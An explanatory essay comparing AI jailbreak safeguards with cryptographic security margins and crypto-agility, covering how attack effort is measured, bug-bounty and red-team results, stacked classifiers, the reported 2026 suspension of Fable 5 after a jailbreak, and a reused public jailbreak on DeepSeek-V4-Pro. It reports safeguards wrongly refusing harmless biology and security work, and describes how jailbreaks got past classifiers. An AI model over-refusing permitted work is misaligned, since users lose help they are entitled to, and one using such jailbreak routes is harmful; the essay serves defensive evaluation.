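Expert hours are the most common unit. They capture skill and ingenuity, which other units miss, but an hour's value depends on the expert. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a red team's membership, its instructions and the number of attack rounds can all change the result significantly. Expert hours are also less informative once AI agents do much of the work.

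Estimates in dollars, such as FAR.AI's, can be compared directly with an attacker's budget and can cover wages, computing and new accounts in one figure. They go out of date as AI gets cheaper, and testers have seldom published them. None of the case studies that *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) reviewed gave the complete monetary cost.

A developer can easily count attempts from its logs, and the number needed to get past a safeguard doesn't change if attackers only get faster. But a prompt copied from the internet counts the same as one that took a week to write.

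Compute, the number of arithmetic operations an attack needs, works well for comparing automated attacks because it doesn't depend on the price of chips. But it leaves out human thought, and outsiders can't calculate it for most closed models because developers don't publish the models' sizes.

The choice of unit can change which safeguard looks best. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four designs that Anthropic tested in bug bounties. The researchers counted a jailbreak as serious if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

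| Design | Testers' queries | Serious jailbreaks | Per 1,000 queries | Reported time to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 27 hours on average, for the four that worked on all eight questions |
| One classifier reading request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 100 hours, for the one that worked on all eight |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 33 hours on average |
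| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 30 hours |

The second and third designs are equally strong when measured by attempts, but the third looks much weaker when measured by hours. The production version does best by attempts, but a single jailbreak is weak evidence. If this version were no better than the older classifiers, testers making 198,000 queries would still have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one jailbreak.

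The table also covers only people who took part in the bounties. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Success rates without costs

Many safety tests measure only how often attacks succeed within a fixed number of tries. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that complies with a harmful request at once and another that complies only on the tenth try. A test that allows ten tries scores both as complete failures, although the second took ten times as much effort to break.

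One way to measure a margin is to adapt the "work factor" from cryptography, which is the effort needed to break a system. Researchers add up the operations performed by the target model, any model that helps the attacker, and the AI judge that checks the answers. They then plot the attacker's success rate against the average compute used per request, and find how much compute the attack needs to succeed on half of the requests. A second measure, the success gained per unit of compute, helps compare attacks that never reach half.

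Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten small open-weight models with three published attacks, allowing up to ten tries per request. The attacks differed greatly in running costs. The results for two models from the same family, one about 15 times larger than the other, show what a success rate can hide:

| Attack | Success on smaller model | Success on larger model | Increase in compute needed to succeed on half |
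|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 99% | 94% | 2.8-fold |
| Most expensive | 99% | 73% | 20-fold |

A developer that tried only the expensive attack might conclude that the larger model was well protected, even though real attackers could use the cheap one.

Most of the 20-fold increase probably comes from measuring the attacks in computation. Each try against a model 15 times larger takes roughly 15 times as much computation, even if the model resists no better. When someone attacks a closed model, the developer's computers do that computation and the attacker pays only the advertised price. Compute is therefore a poor substitute for dollars in estimating what an attacker can afford.

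Safety training had mixed effects too. In one pair of models, it raised the compute needed for two of the attacks by 16% and 43%. But the attack that used the most compute reached a 50% success rate against the safety-trained model, which it had never done against the original. The compute needed to break the safety-trained model with the least compute-intensive attack also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm. Harassment required the most and cybercrime the least, so an average would overstate the model's protection against cybercrime.

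Even the attack that used the most computing time took only about one to three minutes on a single graphics chip per request. Ehghaghi and colleagues didn't test frontier models or attacks that adapt to a defence, so their ratios may not apply to products like Fable 5. Their results are still a good reason to report the least computing time a successful attack needed alongside any success rate.

### Giving the red team a head start

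Developers can allow for stronger attackers by giving the red team an easier task than real attackers would face. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests telling the team exactly how the safeguards work, or loosening their thresholds. It also recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who built the safeguards, so the two groups don't share blind spots.

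Telling the testing team about the safeguard's design helps a developer prepare for attackers who later learn it from a leak or months of probing. Looser thresholds help the developer prepare for attackers with more time and more attempts. Neither prepares the developer for a future AI tool that finds a kind of weakness nobody on the team would have thought to look for.

A developer could measure how much of a head start testers get from knowing a system's design by running the test with and without that knowledge. Suppose that comparable teams need 40 hours to break the normal system, but only 10 hours when they know its design. Knowing the design makes the attack four times as fast, a difference of two bits on the cryptographers' scale. If the developer's safety claim requires an attack to take at least 10 hours, the claim would still hold against attackers who don't know the design and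 work up to four times as fast as the testers.

### Blocking harmless requests

Anthropic uses "safety margin" differently, to mean that its classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. According to a follow-up post by Anthropic, the margin covers a large fraction of low-risk security work, such as looking for software flaws that other tools can already find, and some purely defensive work.

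This helps against attackers who are slightly better than the testers at making a harmful request look innocent, and it limits the damage when an attacker gets only a little way past the classifier. It does much less against an attack that gets plainly harmful requests through, as the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack did.

The margin burdens ordinary users when a safeguard refuses their harmless requests. Anthropic's first classifiers, described in 2025, refused 0.38% of real requests, or about one in 260. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports 0.05%, or one in 2,000, for the production version, which Anthropic ran in the background on a month of real traffic from December 2025. Both figures include any requests that deserved to be refused, so the rates of wrongful refusal may be lower. Better design may not explain the whole improvement, because the researchers' own version of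 the older classifiers refused only 0.073%.

Fable 5's classifiers are far more cautious. When they block a request, a less capable model answers instead. The website Tech Jacks Solutions reports that, in Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05%, because a session can contain many requests. If each session had 50 requests, each with an independent 0.1% chance of triggering the classifiers, about 4.9% of sessions would trigger them at least once.

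Safeguards can also affect some users much more than others, which an average doesn't show. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. With the safeguards on, its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank fell from second to 94th, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. A biologist would find the model nearly useless for work, while a programmer might hardly notice the safeguards.

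In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. Fable 5 still wouldn't help with professional work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic said the original, broader classifier had let it release the model weeks or months earlier than if it had waited for a more precise one.

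The company also checked that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful requests, but the announcement doesn't report how much effort or money an attack took before and after the change. The classifier may have become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, which would help users without helping attackers. It may also have become somewhat easier to get past. The number of harmless requests it blocks can't show which happened, because that number measures the margin's burden on users, not how hard the margin makes attacks.

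### Stacking layers

Developers also combine several safeguards so that an attacker who gets past one still has to get past the others. Suppose a system has three layers, each of which misses 10% of harmful requests. If their mistakes are independent, only one harmful request in 1,000 gets past all three. If they all miss the same requests, one in ten gets through, and two of the layers add nothing.

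Real systems fall between these extremes. Google DeepMind researchers describe the mistakes of different monitoring methods as "somewhat decorrelated". *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that a simple detector that reads the protected model's internal activity agreed less with a separate classifier than two separate classifiers agreed with each other. It also reports that combining the detector with a classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone.

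Layers work best against an attacker with a ready-made way past one of them, such as a novice who has bought a jailbreak but doesn't know how to avoid an account ban. They are weaker against someone who can test an attack on the whole system and improve it until it passes every layer. In the three-layer example, suppose a new AI tool raises each layer's miss rate fivefold, from 10% to 50%. If the layers remain independent, the share of harmful requests that get through all three rises 125-fold, from 0.1% to 12.5%.

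The evidence that the layers are independent also comes from past attacks. Anthropic's researchers measured independence on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers, and an automated attacker might find weaknesses that the layers share. Some layers also aren't fully separate. In the production system, a detector that uses little compute passes only about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that uses more. This saves a lot of computing, but the classifier can't catch an attack that the detector doesn't pass on.

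### Too much caution

A developer could combine all these precautions and add more at every stage, but Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative tests risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no reason. If a developer estimates risk by multiplying five quantities and sets each three times too high, the estimate will be 243 times too high.

Giving a red team too large a head start causes a similar problem. A red team that knows the whole design, faces weakened classifiers and has unlimited time will probably break every system it tests, so its results won't distinguish a good safeguard from a bad one. A developer can reduce this problem by setting the red team's advantages in advance and also publishing the result of testing without them.

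### What a cipher has that a safeguard lacks

Cryptographers can agree on a cipher's margin partly because they agree on what counts as breaking it. If someone recovers the key with less work than the designers claimed was necessary, the claim is false, and other experts can check the attack. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that jailbreak research lacks such a standard because "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers often use an AI model to judge whether an answer is harmful. A safeguard that resembles the judge can then get an almost perfect score, even if it fails on the requests that the judge gets wrong.

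The launch of Fable 5 led to this kind of dispute. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) said that people had bypassed the model's restriction on creating cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks reported so far were minor and had reached only its safety margin or, at worst, ambiguous requests. One report, which alarmed the US government, described how Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

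That is good evidence that the jailbreak gave attackers little they didn't already have. But Anthropic also sets the limits of the margin, so it has a large say in which jailbreaks count. The company acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to rate jailbreaks, and has drafted a five-level severity scale with several partners.

Under the draft, a rating depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw that month would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell. This makes sense for judging danger, but a safeguard's margin can then change even if the safeguard and the attack stay the same.

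Ciphers also have public designs. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, cryptographers assume that the attacker knows how the system works and keep only the key secret. AI developers keep much more hidden. Fable 5 launched with hidden safeguards against helping users develop advanced AI models. After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised and made the safeguards visible.

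Secrecy can slow attackers down, but it also makes a margin hard for outsiders to verify. Rando and colleagues point out that companies often update closed models without saying so, so researchers may not know which version they tested. If a safeguard's design leaks, the developer may also lose part of the protection, whereas a cipher's users still have their secret keys after its design leaks.

The most important difference concerns how much work an attack takes. Cryptographers usually can't prove a minimum, but they share an estimate for the best known attack and know how that work grows with key length. A designer who wants another 20 bits of security knows what to change and how much slower the cipher will become.

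An AI safeguard has no setting that makes attacks harder by a known amount. Making a classifier stricter should make some attacks harder, but nobody can say in advance whether it will double the effort they take or raise it by 5%. Attackers can also phrase a request in almost any way, so nobody can list the possible attacks and work out which takes the least effort.

AI safeguards also start with much less protection than cryptographic schemes. The UK AI Security Institute's 40-fold increase in the time needed to break a model, from ten minutes to about seven hours, is impressive progress for a safeguard, but it amounts to only 5.3 bits. The signature scheme HAWK-512 lost 42 bits and was still impractical to attack. If the seven-hour model lost a tenth as many, 4.2 bits, an expert could break it in about 23 minutes.

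### Comparing costs over time

A measurement can be useful for comparing models even if nobody accepts it as the minimum effort an attack requires. If the same team uses the same tools and definition of success on two models, and one takes 40 times as long to break, that difference matters to a buyer or regulator. *State of Jailbreaks* reports that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Imprecise timing alone is unlikely to explain differences this large.

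Some rankings are also fairly stable. When Ehghaghi and colleagues repeated their tests with a second set of harmful requests, the new rankings had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the originals on every measure. But rankings can change with the type of attack, as the safety-trained model's did. A comparison therefore needs several kinds of attack, and the successful attack that takes the fewest resources should count most.

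Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack, but they object that progress against typical attacks is different from progress against the worst ones, and that poor evaluations make both hard to track. This is a strong objection to treating a rise in the average difficulty of attacks as proof of safety, but a weaker one to treating a fall in their cost as a warning, because one cheap, repeatable attack is enough to show that protection has worsened.

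A developer has to separate attackers' progress from its own to get that warning. It can test each new model with the same old attacks to see whether its defences against them have improved. It can also measure how much attackers have improved by testing the latest attack tools on an old model, if it has kept a frozen copy of that model and its safeguards.

Suppose that a red team needs 40 hours to break the frozen copy in January, 20 hours in May and 10 hours in September. Real criminals might need twice as long or half as long, but their time would still be halving every four months. If the developer has decided to act before the red team's time falls below five hours, it can expect to have until the following January. The developer can't use a gradual trend like this to predict an entirely new kind of attack, such as the automated one that beat Anthropic's original classifiers.

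## How quickly can a broken safeguard be replaced?

A developer that didn't foresee a new kind of attack can still limit the harm by replacing the broken safeguard quickly. In the best-documented case so far, Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline within hours of a US government order in June 2026 and brought it back with a new classifier 19 days later. But Anthropic could fix the weakness only because the people who found it reported it.

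Cryptographers learned the value of crypto-agility from replacements that took decades. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility*, a NIST white paper by Barker, Chen and colleagues (2025), defines crypto-agility as the capabilities needed to replace and adapt algorithms "while preserving security and ongoing operations". They issued an updated edition in June 2026.

In 1999, Triple DES became a stopgap for the ageing DES cipher. NIST standardised the permanent replacement, AES, in 2001, but didn't disallow Triple DES until 2024. Replacing SHA-1, a function used in digital signatures, is taking even longer. Researchers found in 2005 that it was weaker than intended, and NIST now recommends that users finish moving off it by the end of 2030. Replacement has been slow because designers often built algorithms into products in ways that were hard to change, and because updated systems still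 had to communicate with old ones.

### What makes an algorithm replaceable

An organisation first needs an inventory of where it uses each algorithm, including in products it buys, or it won't know what to fix when one breaks. Barker and colleagues recommend ranking the entries by how critical the data is, so that the most important systems change first.

The algorithms also have to be interchangeable. An email program, for example, should call its cipher from a separate library through a standard interface, so that an administrator can change the cipher without anyone rewriting the program. The administrator can also forbid an old cipher for new messages while still allowing it to decrypt stored ones. Changing an algorithm is much harder in hardware. Nobody can change a function built into an ordinary chip, so Barker and colleagues suggest choosing the most conservative version at the start.

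Computers that communicate with each other must use the same algorithms. In many protocols, each computer lists the algorithms it supports, and the connection uses the best ones they share. New algorithms can then spread gradually without cutting off users who haven't updated.

Negotiation also makes a downgrade attack possible, in which an attacker interferes so that two computers settle on a weak algorithm even though both support a stronger one. To prevent this, the protocol has to protect the negotiation against tampering. Removing the weak algorithm would be safer still, but administrators often hesitate because some users might no longer be able to connect.

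### The equivalent parts of an AI system

Classifiers are the easiest part of an AI system to replace because they are separate from the model they protect. A developer can retrain a classifier without changing the model, and the hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case does so every day.

Refusal training is harder to replace because it is part of the model itself. Changing it may alter the model's behaviour elsewhere, so the developer has to repeat many of its tests. A developer that hosts its own model can eventually install a retrained version, but it cannot replace the copies of an open-weight model that others have already downloaded.

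Access rules can change fastest, because a developer can suspend an account or a whole product without training anything. But the developer can enforce a rule only if it can tell which users the rule covers. If it can't, it may have to choose between ignoring the rule and shutting everyone out.

Logs serve some of the same purposes as an inventory. When someone reports a jailbreak, a developer can search its logs for other people who used it and see what answers they got. The logs also provide realistic examples for testing a new classifier. This is why Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the company says that the policy has real downsides with customers but lets it research and mitigate jailbreaks.

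A fallback model keeps the service running when a safeguard blocks a request. For Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. In cryptography, falling back to an older algorithm is usually dangerous because it gives weaker protection. But an older AI model may be safer because it is less capable, as long as it isn't capable enough to give a dangerous answer to the blocked request.

An attacker's closest equivalent to a downgrade attack is switching to a model with weaker safeguards. A developer can prevent some of this by retiring its older models or updating their safeguards, but it can't control its competitors' models. In FAR.AI's July tests, an attacker who had failed against Fable 5 could have switched to Grok 4.5, which was far cheaper to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore argues that overall security depends heavily on the least secure frontier models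 an attacker can use.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In the preceding weeks, the company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. In the month before launch, Anthropic had also moved staff from other teams, doubling the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem.

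Within two days of the release, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way past some of the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to the treasury secretary. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

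The next day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and, without explaining the threat, gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic left the models online. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States.

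Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it couldn't keep the models available to Americans alone and disabled both for everyone. Users lost access by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived. Businesses in finance, health care and critical infrastructure lost systems they used in their daily work, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026).

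Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington, but talks were deadlocked by 16 June. Some access returned ten days later. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter from Lutnick that allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list at any time. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that over 100 companies and federal agencies were approved.

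The version with fewer safeguards came back first because the government could restrict it to organisations it trusted. Fable 5 is for the general public, so its safety depends much more on its classifiers. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

### What Anthropic replaced

Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also says that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Fable 5 notifies the user whenever the classifier blocks a request.

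The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic accepted these false alarms to get the model back sooner and promised to reduce them over the following weeks. This may be a sensible response to an emergency, but some of the disruption to users continues after the model returns.

The 99% figure applies to a single known technique and doesn't show how well the classifier handles altered versions of it. Even with that technique, if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, though Anthropic might ban the account first. A developer would learn more by giving the new classifier to the people who found the original weakness and recording how long they take to get past it.

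When Fable 5's classifier blocks a request, the request can be sent to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report, so the fallback might produce much the same result unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop it. This doesn't matter much if the behaviour was as harmless as Anthropic believes, but if it was dangerous, replacing Fable 5's classifier solved only part of the problem.

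The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the US Commerce Department, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Outsiders may have little chance to check this, because officials had reportedly told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

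It is also unclear how much the classifier mattered to the government's decision. Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it wasn't immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to one of Lutnick's letters, as reported in Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

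The 18 days between the order and its withdrawal therefore include negotiations as well as technical work. Anthropic hasn't said how long training and testing the classifier took. The whole process took less than the one-month grace period in Clymer and colleagues' example, but Anthropic had an unusually strong incentive to hurry and only one reported technique to block. A smaller developer facing several unfamiliar jailbreaks might need much longer.

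### Was the suspension justified?

The government presented the order as a response to a national-security risk. Lutnick wrote in his letter of 12 June that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he referred them to CAISI's role in assessing models.

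Other officials mainly criticised Anthropic's response. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A senior White House official told Politico, as quoted by the privacy association IAPP, that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials believed that the workaround had unlocked the more powerful version's full cyber abilities.

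Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. It said Amazon's technique was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that weaker models could also find. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything. Anthropic also argued that if regulators recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, developers would essentially have to stop releasing new models.

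Some outside experts agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response to it seemed "way out of line". She said the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that software defenders need to ask. Anthropic had given her the report, so she wasn't a randomly chosen reviewer, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

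Anthropic's account of the finding is more convincing than the officials' account. Anthropic named the weaker models that could do the same work, whereas officials have published no evidence that the technique gave access to Fable 5's full abilities. But a test of what Amazon's researchers obtained can't show what someone else might have achieved by developing the technique further, as the UK AI Security Institute's testers had done with their own jailbreak before launch.

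The government also had reason to be cautious even if the finding was minor. As the Center for AI Safety points out, Anthropic had judged the version without safeguards too dangerous for the public. Evidence that people could easily remove those safeguards would have been alarming, and on 12 June officials may not have known how far the technique could go. A temporary restriction while experts checked would have been easier to defend than an order that shut out every user for 19 days. An agreed scale for rating jailbreaks, which Anthropic and other companies are now drafting, might help settle such disputes sooner.

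Some officials wanted the delay for a different reason. One told Axios that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national-security systems, which might take a few weeks (*Scoop*, 2026). A better classifier wouldn't have met that concern, and the delay would have been useful only if the government used the time to fix its systems.

### A jailbreak that nobody fixed

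In May 2026, a month before the dispute over Fable 5, researchers at FAR.AI found a much more serious weakness in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model refused every harmful request the researchers made directly. But a jailbreak that someone had already shared on social media for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on the new model.

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that this jailbreak took about 15 minutes of effort and succeeded 100% of the time. Two other attacks took about 45 and 150 minutes, and each succeeded 99.6% of the time. The requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its normal ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

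Struppek and colleagues attacked the model through DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have added a classifier or installed a retrained model. DeepSeek's inability to repair downloaded copies therefore doesn't explain the test result. The company could also have tried the public jailbreak on the new model before releasing it. If DeepSeek updated the safeguards between the two models, the update didn't stop that jailbreak.

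Anthropic and DeepSeek differed more in what they did than in what they technically could do. Anthropic replaced a safeguard because of a finding it considered minor, but only after the government intervened. DeepSeek replaced its whole model, but a universal jailbreak still worked on the new one. A simple precaution would be to keep every reported jailbreak and test each new version against all of them, as software engineers do with old bugs in regression testing.

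Other developers share DeepSeek's problem. FAR.AI found that every weakness exposed by its July leaderboard involved a known class of attack for which defences already existed. Alongside the leaderboard, it published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards based entirely on defences that some developers already use. A developer that met such a standard would remove many easy routes for attackers.

### What fast patching cannot fix

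A developer can't start repairing a weakness it doesn't know about. Amazon's researchers reported their finding, but criminals would not report theirs. Suppose that a criminal group uses a jailbreak for 90 days before the developer notices, and the repair then takes 18 days. Halving the repair time would shorten the group's access from 108 days to 99, while detecting the jailbreak a month earlier would shorten it to about 78.

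Logs help a developer investigate past misuse only if it keeps them long enough. If Anthropic deleted its logs after 30 days, a search on day 90 would miss the first two months of use. The company could stop further misuse but might never learn what the attackers had already obtained. Keeping logs longer would allow a more complete investigation but give customers less privacy.

Even weaknesses that developers detect at once can become a problem if attackers find new ones faster than developers repair them. Suppose attackers need 60 days to find a new jailbreak after each repair, and the developer needs 20 days to fix it. If the model stays online throughout, it is vulnerable for 20 days out of every 80, or 25% of the time. If better AI tools cut the search to six days, the model is vulnerable for 20 days out of every 26, or 77% of the time. The developer would have to make each repair in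 two days to get back to 25%.

This concern is realistic because the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch. AI could also speed up repairs by generating new attacks for classifiers to learn from. But developers, unlike attackers, also have to check that a new classifier doesn't block too many legitimate users or let old attacks through again.

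The replacement may also share the weakness of the safeguard it replaces. Cryptographers try to keep alternatives that depend on different mathematical assumptions, so that a discovery that breaks one leaves another intact. Some protocols combine an older public-key algorithm with a post-quantum one, on the assumption that at least one will stay secure. When an attack ended HAWK's candidacy in July, users could still rely on the signature standards NIST had already approved.

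AI developers have no comparable set of alternatives. Refusal training and classifiers both depend on AI systems recognising a harmful request or answer. If attackers find something that such systems generally fail to recognise, a new classifier may fail in the same way as the old one. Anthropic can keep replacing its classifiers, but it thinks people will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually.

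Access rules are more independent because they are based on who the user is rather than what a request looks like. A jailbreak that gets past every classifier wouldn't put a criminal on the list of organisations approved to use Mythos 5. An attacker might still steal an account from one of those organisations, and a short list excludes most of the people who could benefit from the model. But a developer with both classifiers and access rules can tighten one while it repairs the other.

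Rapid replacement also leaves less time for scrutiny. AES has withstood 25 years of attempts to break it, while Fable 5's new classifier was less than three weeks old when the public began using it. Each emergency classifier also complicates the system. Barker and colleagues warn that complexity can create new openings for attackers, and recommend removing disallowed algorithms instead of supporting them indefinitely. An AI developer that adds a classifier after every incident would similarly need to test how its classifiers work together and remove those that no longer help.

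When an organisation can't replace a broken algorithm in time, Barker and colleagues advise it to use other security controls to reduce the damage. For AI-assisted cyberattacks, that could mean repairing the software that attackers would target. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, similarly told Herrera and Nolan during the Fable 5 dispute that the government should concentrate on strengthening security instead of policing a model's existence, because people or AI models will expose software flaws sooner or later. Such repairs would protect against both a jailbroken Fable 5 and attackers using models that no developer can patch.

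## How early must the replacement begin?

When replacing a method takes years, an organisation has to start before anyone has broken it. Governments have therefore set dates for abandoning RSA and elliptic-curve encryption, even though nobody is known to have built a quantum computer large enough to break them.

For secret data the danger starts even earlier, because an attacker can copy encrypted messages today and keep them until a quantum computer can decrypt them. Cryptographers call this "harvest now, decrypt later". A medical record that a hospital sends this year may still be sensitive in 2040, and switching to a better algorithm in 2035 would not protect a copy the attacker already has.

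### Mosca's inequality

NIST's draft migration plan, written by Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024), in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, explains the urgency with a rule known as Mosca's theorem. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years the migration will take, and *z* the number of years until a quantum computer can break the old encryption. An organisation is in trouble if

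*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose that a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, its migration will take 7 years, and the quantum computer is 12 years away. A record sent under the old encryption just before the migration ends in year 7 must stay secret until year 17 (7 + 10), but attackers can read it from year 12, so it is exposed for five years. Records sent before year 2 are safe because they stop being sensitive before the computer arrives. Those sent between years 2 and 7 are exposed for part of the time they must stay secret, and the hospital could have prevented this only by starting the migration five years ago.

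Sometimes even an instant migration would be too late. If the quantum computer were only eight years away, records that the hospital sent today would be exposed for two years even if it changed its encryption tomorrow.

Digital signatures usually allow more time. A signature used to log in has to be secure only when the computer checks it, so *x* is close to zero and the organisation has until *z* to finish. But some devices check signatures on their software with code that nobody can update after manufacture. Moody and colleagues advise designing such devices to require quantum-resistant signatures from the start if they might still be in use when quantum computers arrive.

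The migration time *y* is easy to underestimate. Moody and colleagues write that it has historically taken 10 to 20 years to get from a new standard to full use. NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, so at the usual pace organisations would finish between 2034 and 2044. *Post-Quantum Cryptography Update on NIST Standard/Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2026) reports broad adoption of encryption that combines old and new algorithms in TLS 1.3, which protects web traffic. It also reports that work on post-quantum signatures for DNSSEC, which authenticates the internet's address records, had stalled. An organisation that depends on both can't finish migrating until the DNSSEC signatures are ready.

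### Turning an uncertain forecast into dates

Nobody knows *z*. The White House budget office tells agencies only that a code-breaking quantum computer may arrive "in the coming decade" (Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). NIST's draft took its main date from a 2022 presidential memorandum, which set a goal of removing as much of the quantum risk "as is feasible by 2035". The wording suggests the date depended at least as much on how fast agencies could move as on when anyone expected the computer.

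NIST phases out an algorithm in two steps. It first "deprecates" the algorithm, which means organisations may still use it, but the owner of the data must examine the risk and decide whether to accept it. NIST later "disallows" the algorithm, and organisations may no longer use it for the stated purpose. They may still be able to decrypt old files with it, which NIST calls legacy use.

According to the tables reproduced in *NIST's Roadmap*, the draft would have deprecated quantum-vulnerable algorithms with 112-bit strength, such as RSA with 2,048-bit keys, after 2030, and disallowed all quantum-vulnerable algorithms after 2035. NIST had previously planned to disallow the 112-bit versions at the start of 2031, but relaxed that date so that organisations could keep using them while they moved to post-quantum algorithms.

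Moody (2024) invited comments on the draft of *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*. Mike Gardiner asked why stronger versions of the algorithms being phased out should count as acceptable until a few months before NIST disallowed them, and suggested deprecating everything in 2030 or 2033. Mike Ounsworth pointed out that NIST hadn't included a way to bring the dates forward if quantum computing progressed faster than expected.

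NIST published the final version on 27 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*. Earlier reports that it was final were wrong, because NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2017), a publication list that the agency keeps updating, still marked it as a draft in August. The final version keeps the 2035 cutoff but, much as Gardiner suggested, deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve algorithms at all approved key sizes after 2030, according to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026).

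These dates reduce the exposure but don't remove it. If an agency sends a ten-year secret under RSA on the last day of 2030, the secret is safe only if nobody has a suitable quantum computer before the end of 2040. If the agency keeps sending such secrets under RSA until the end of 2035, they are all safe only if nobody has one before the end of 2045.

### A smaller machine would be enough

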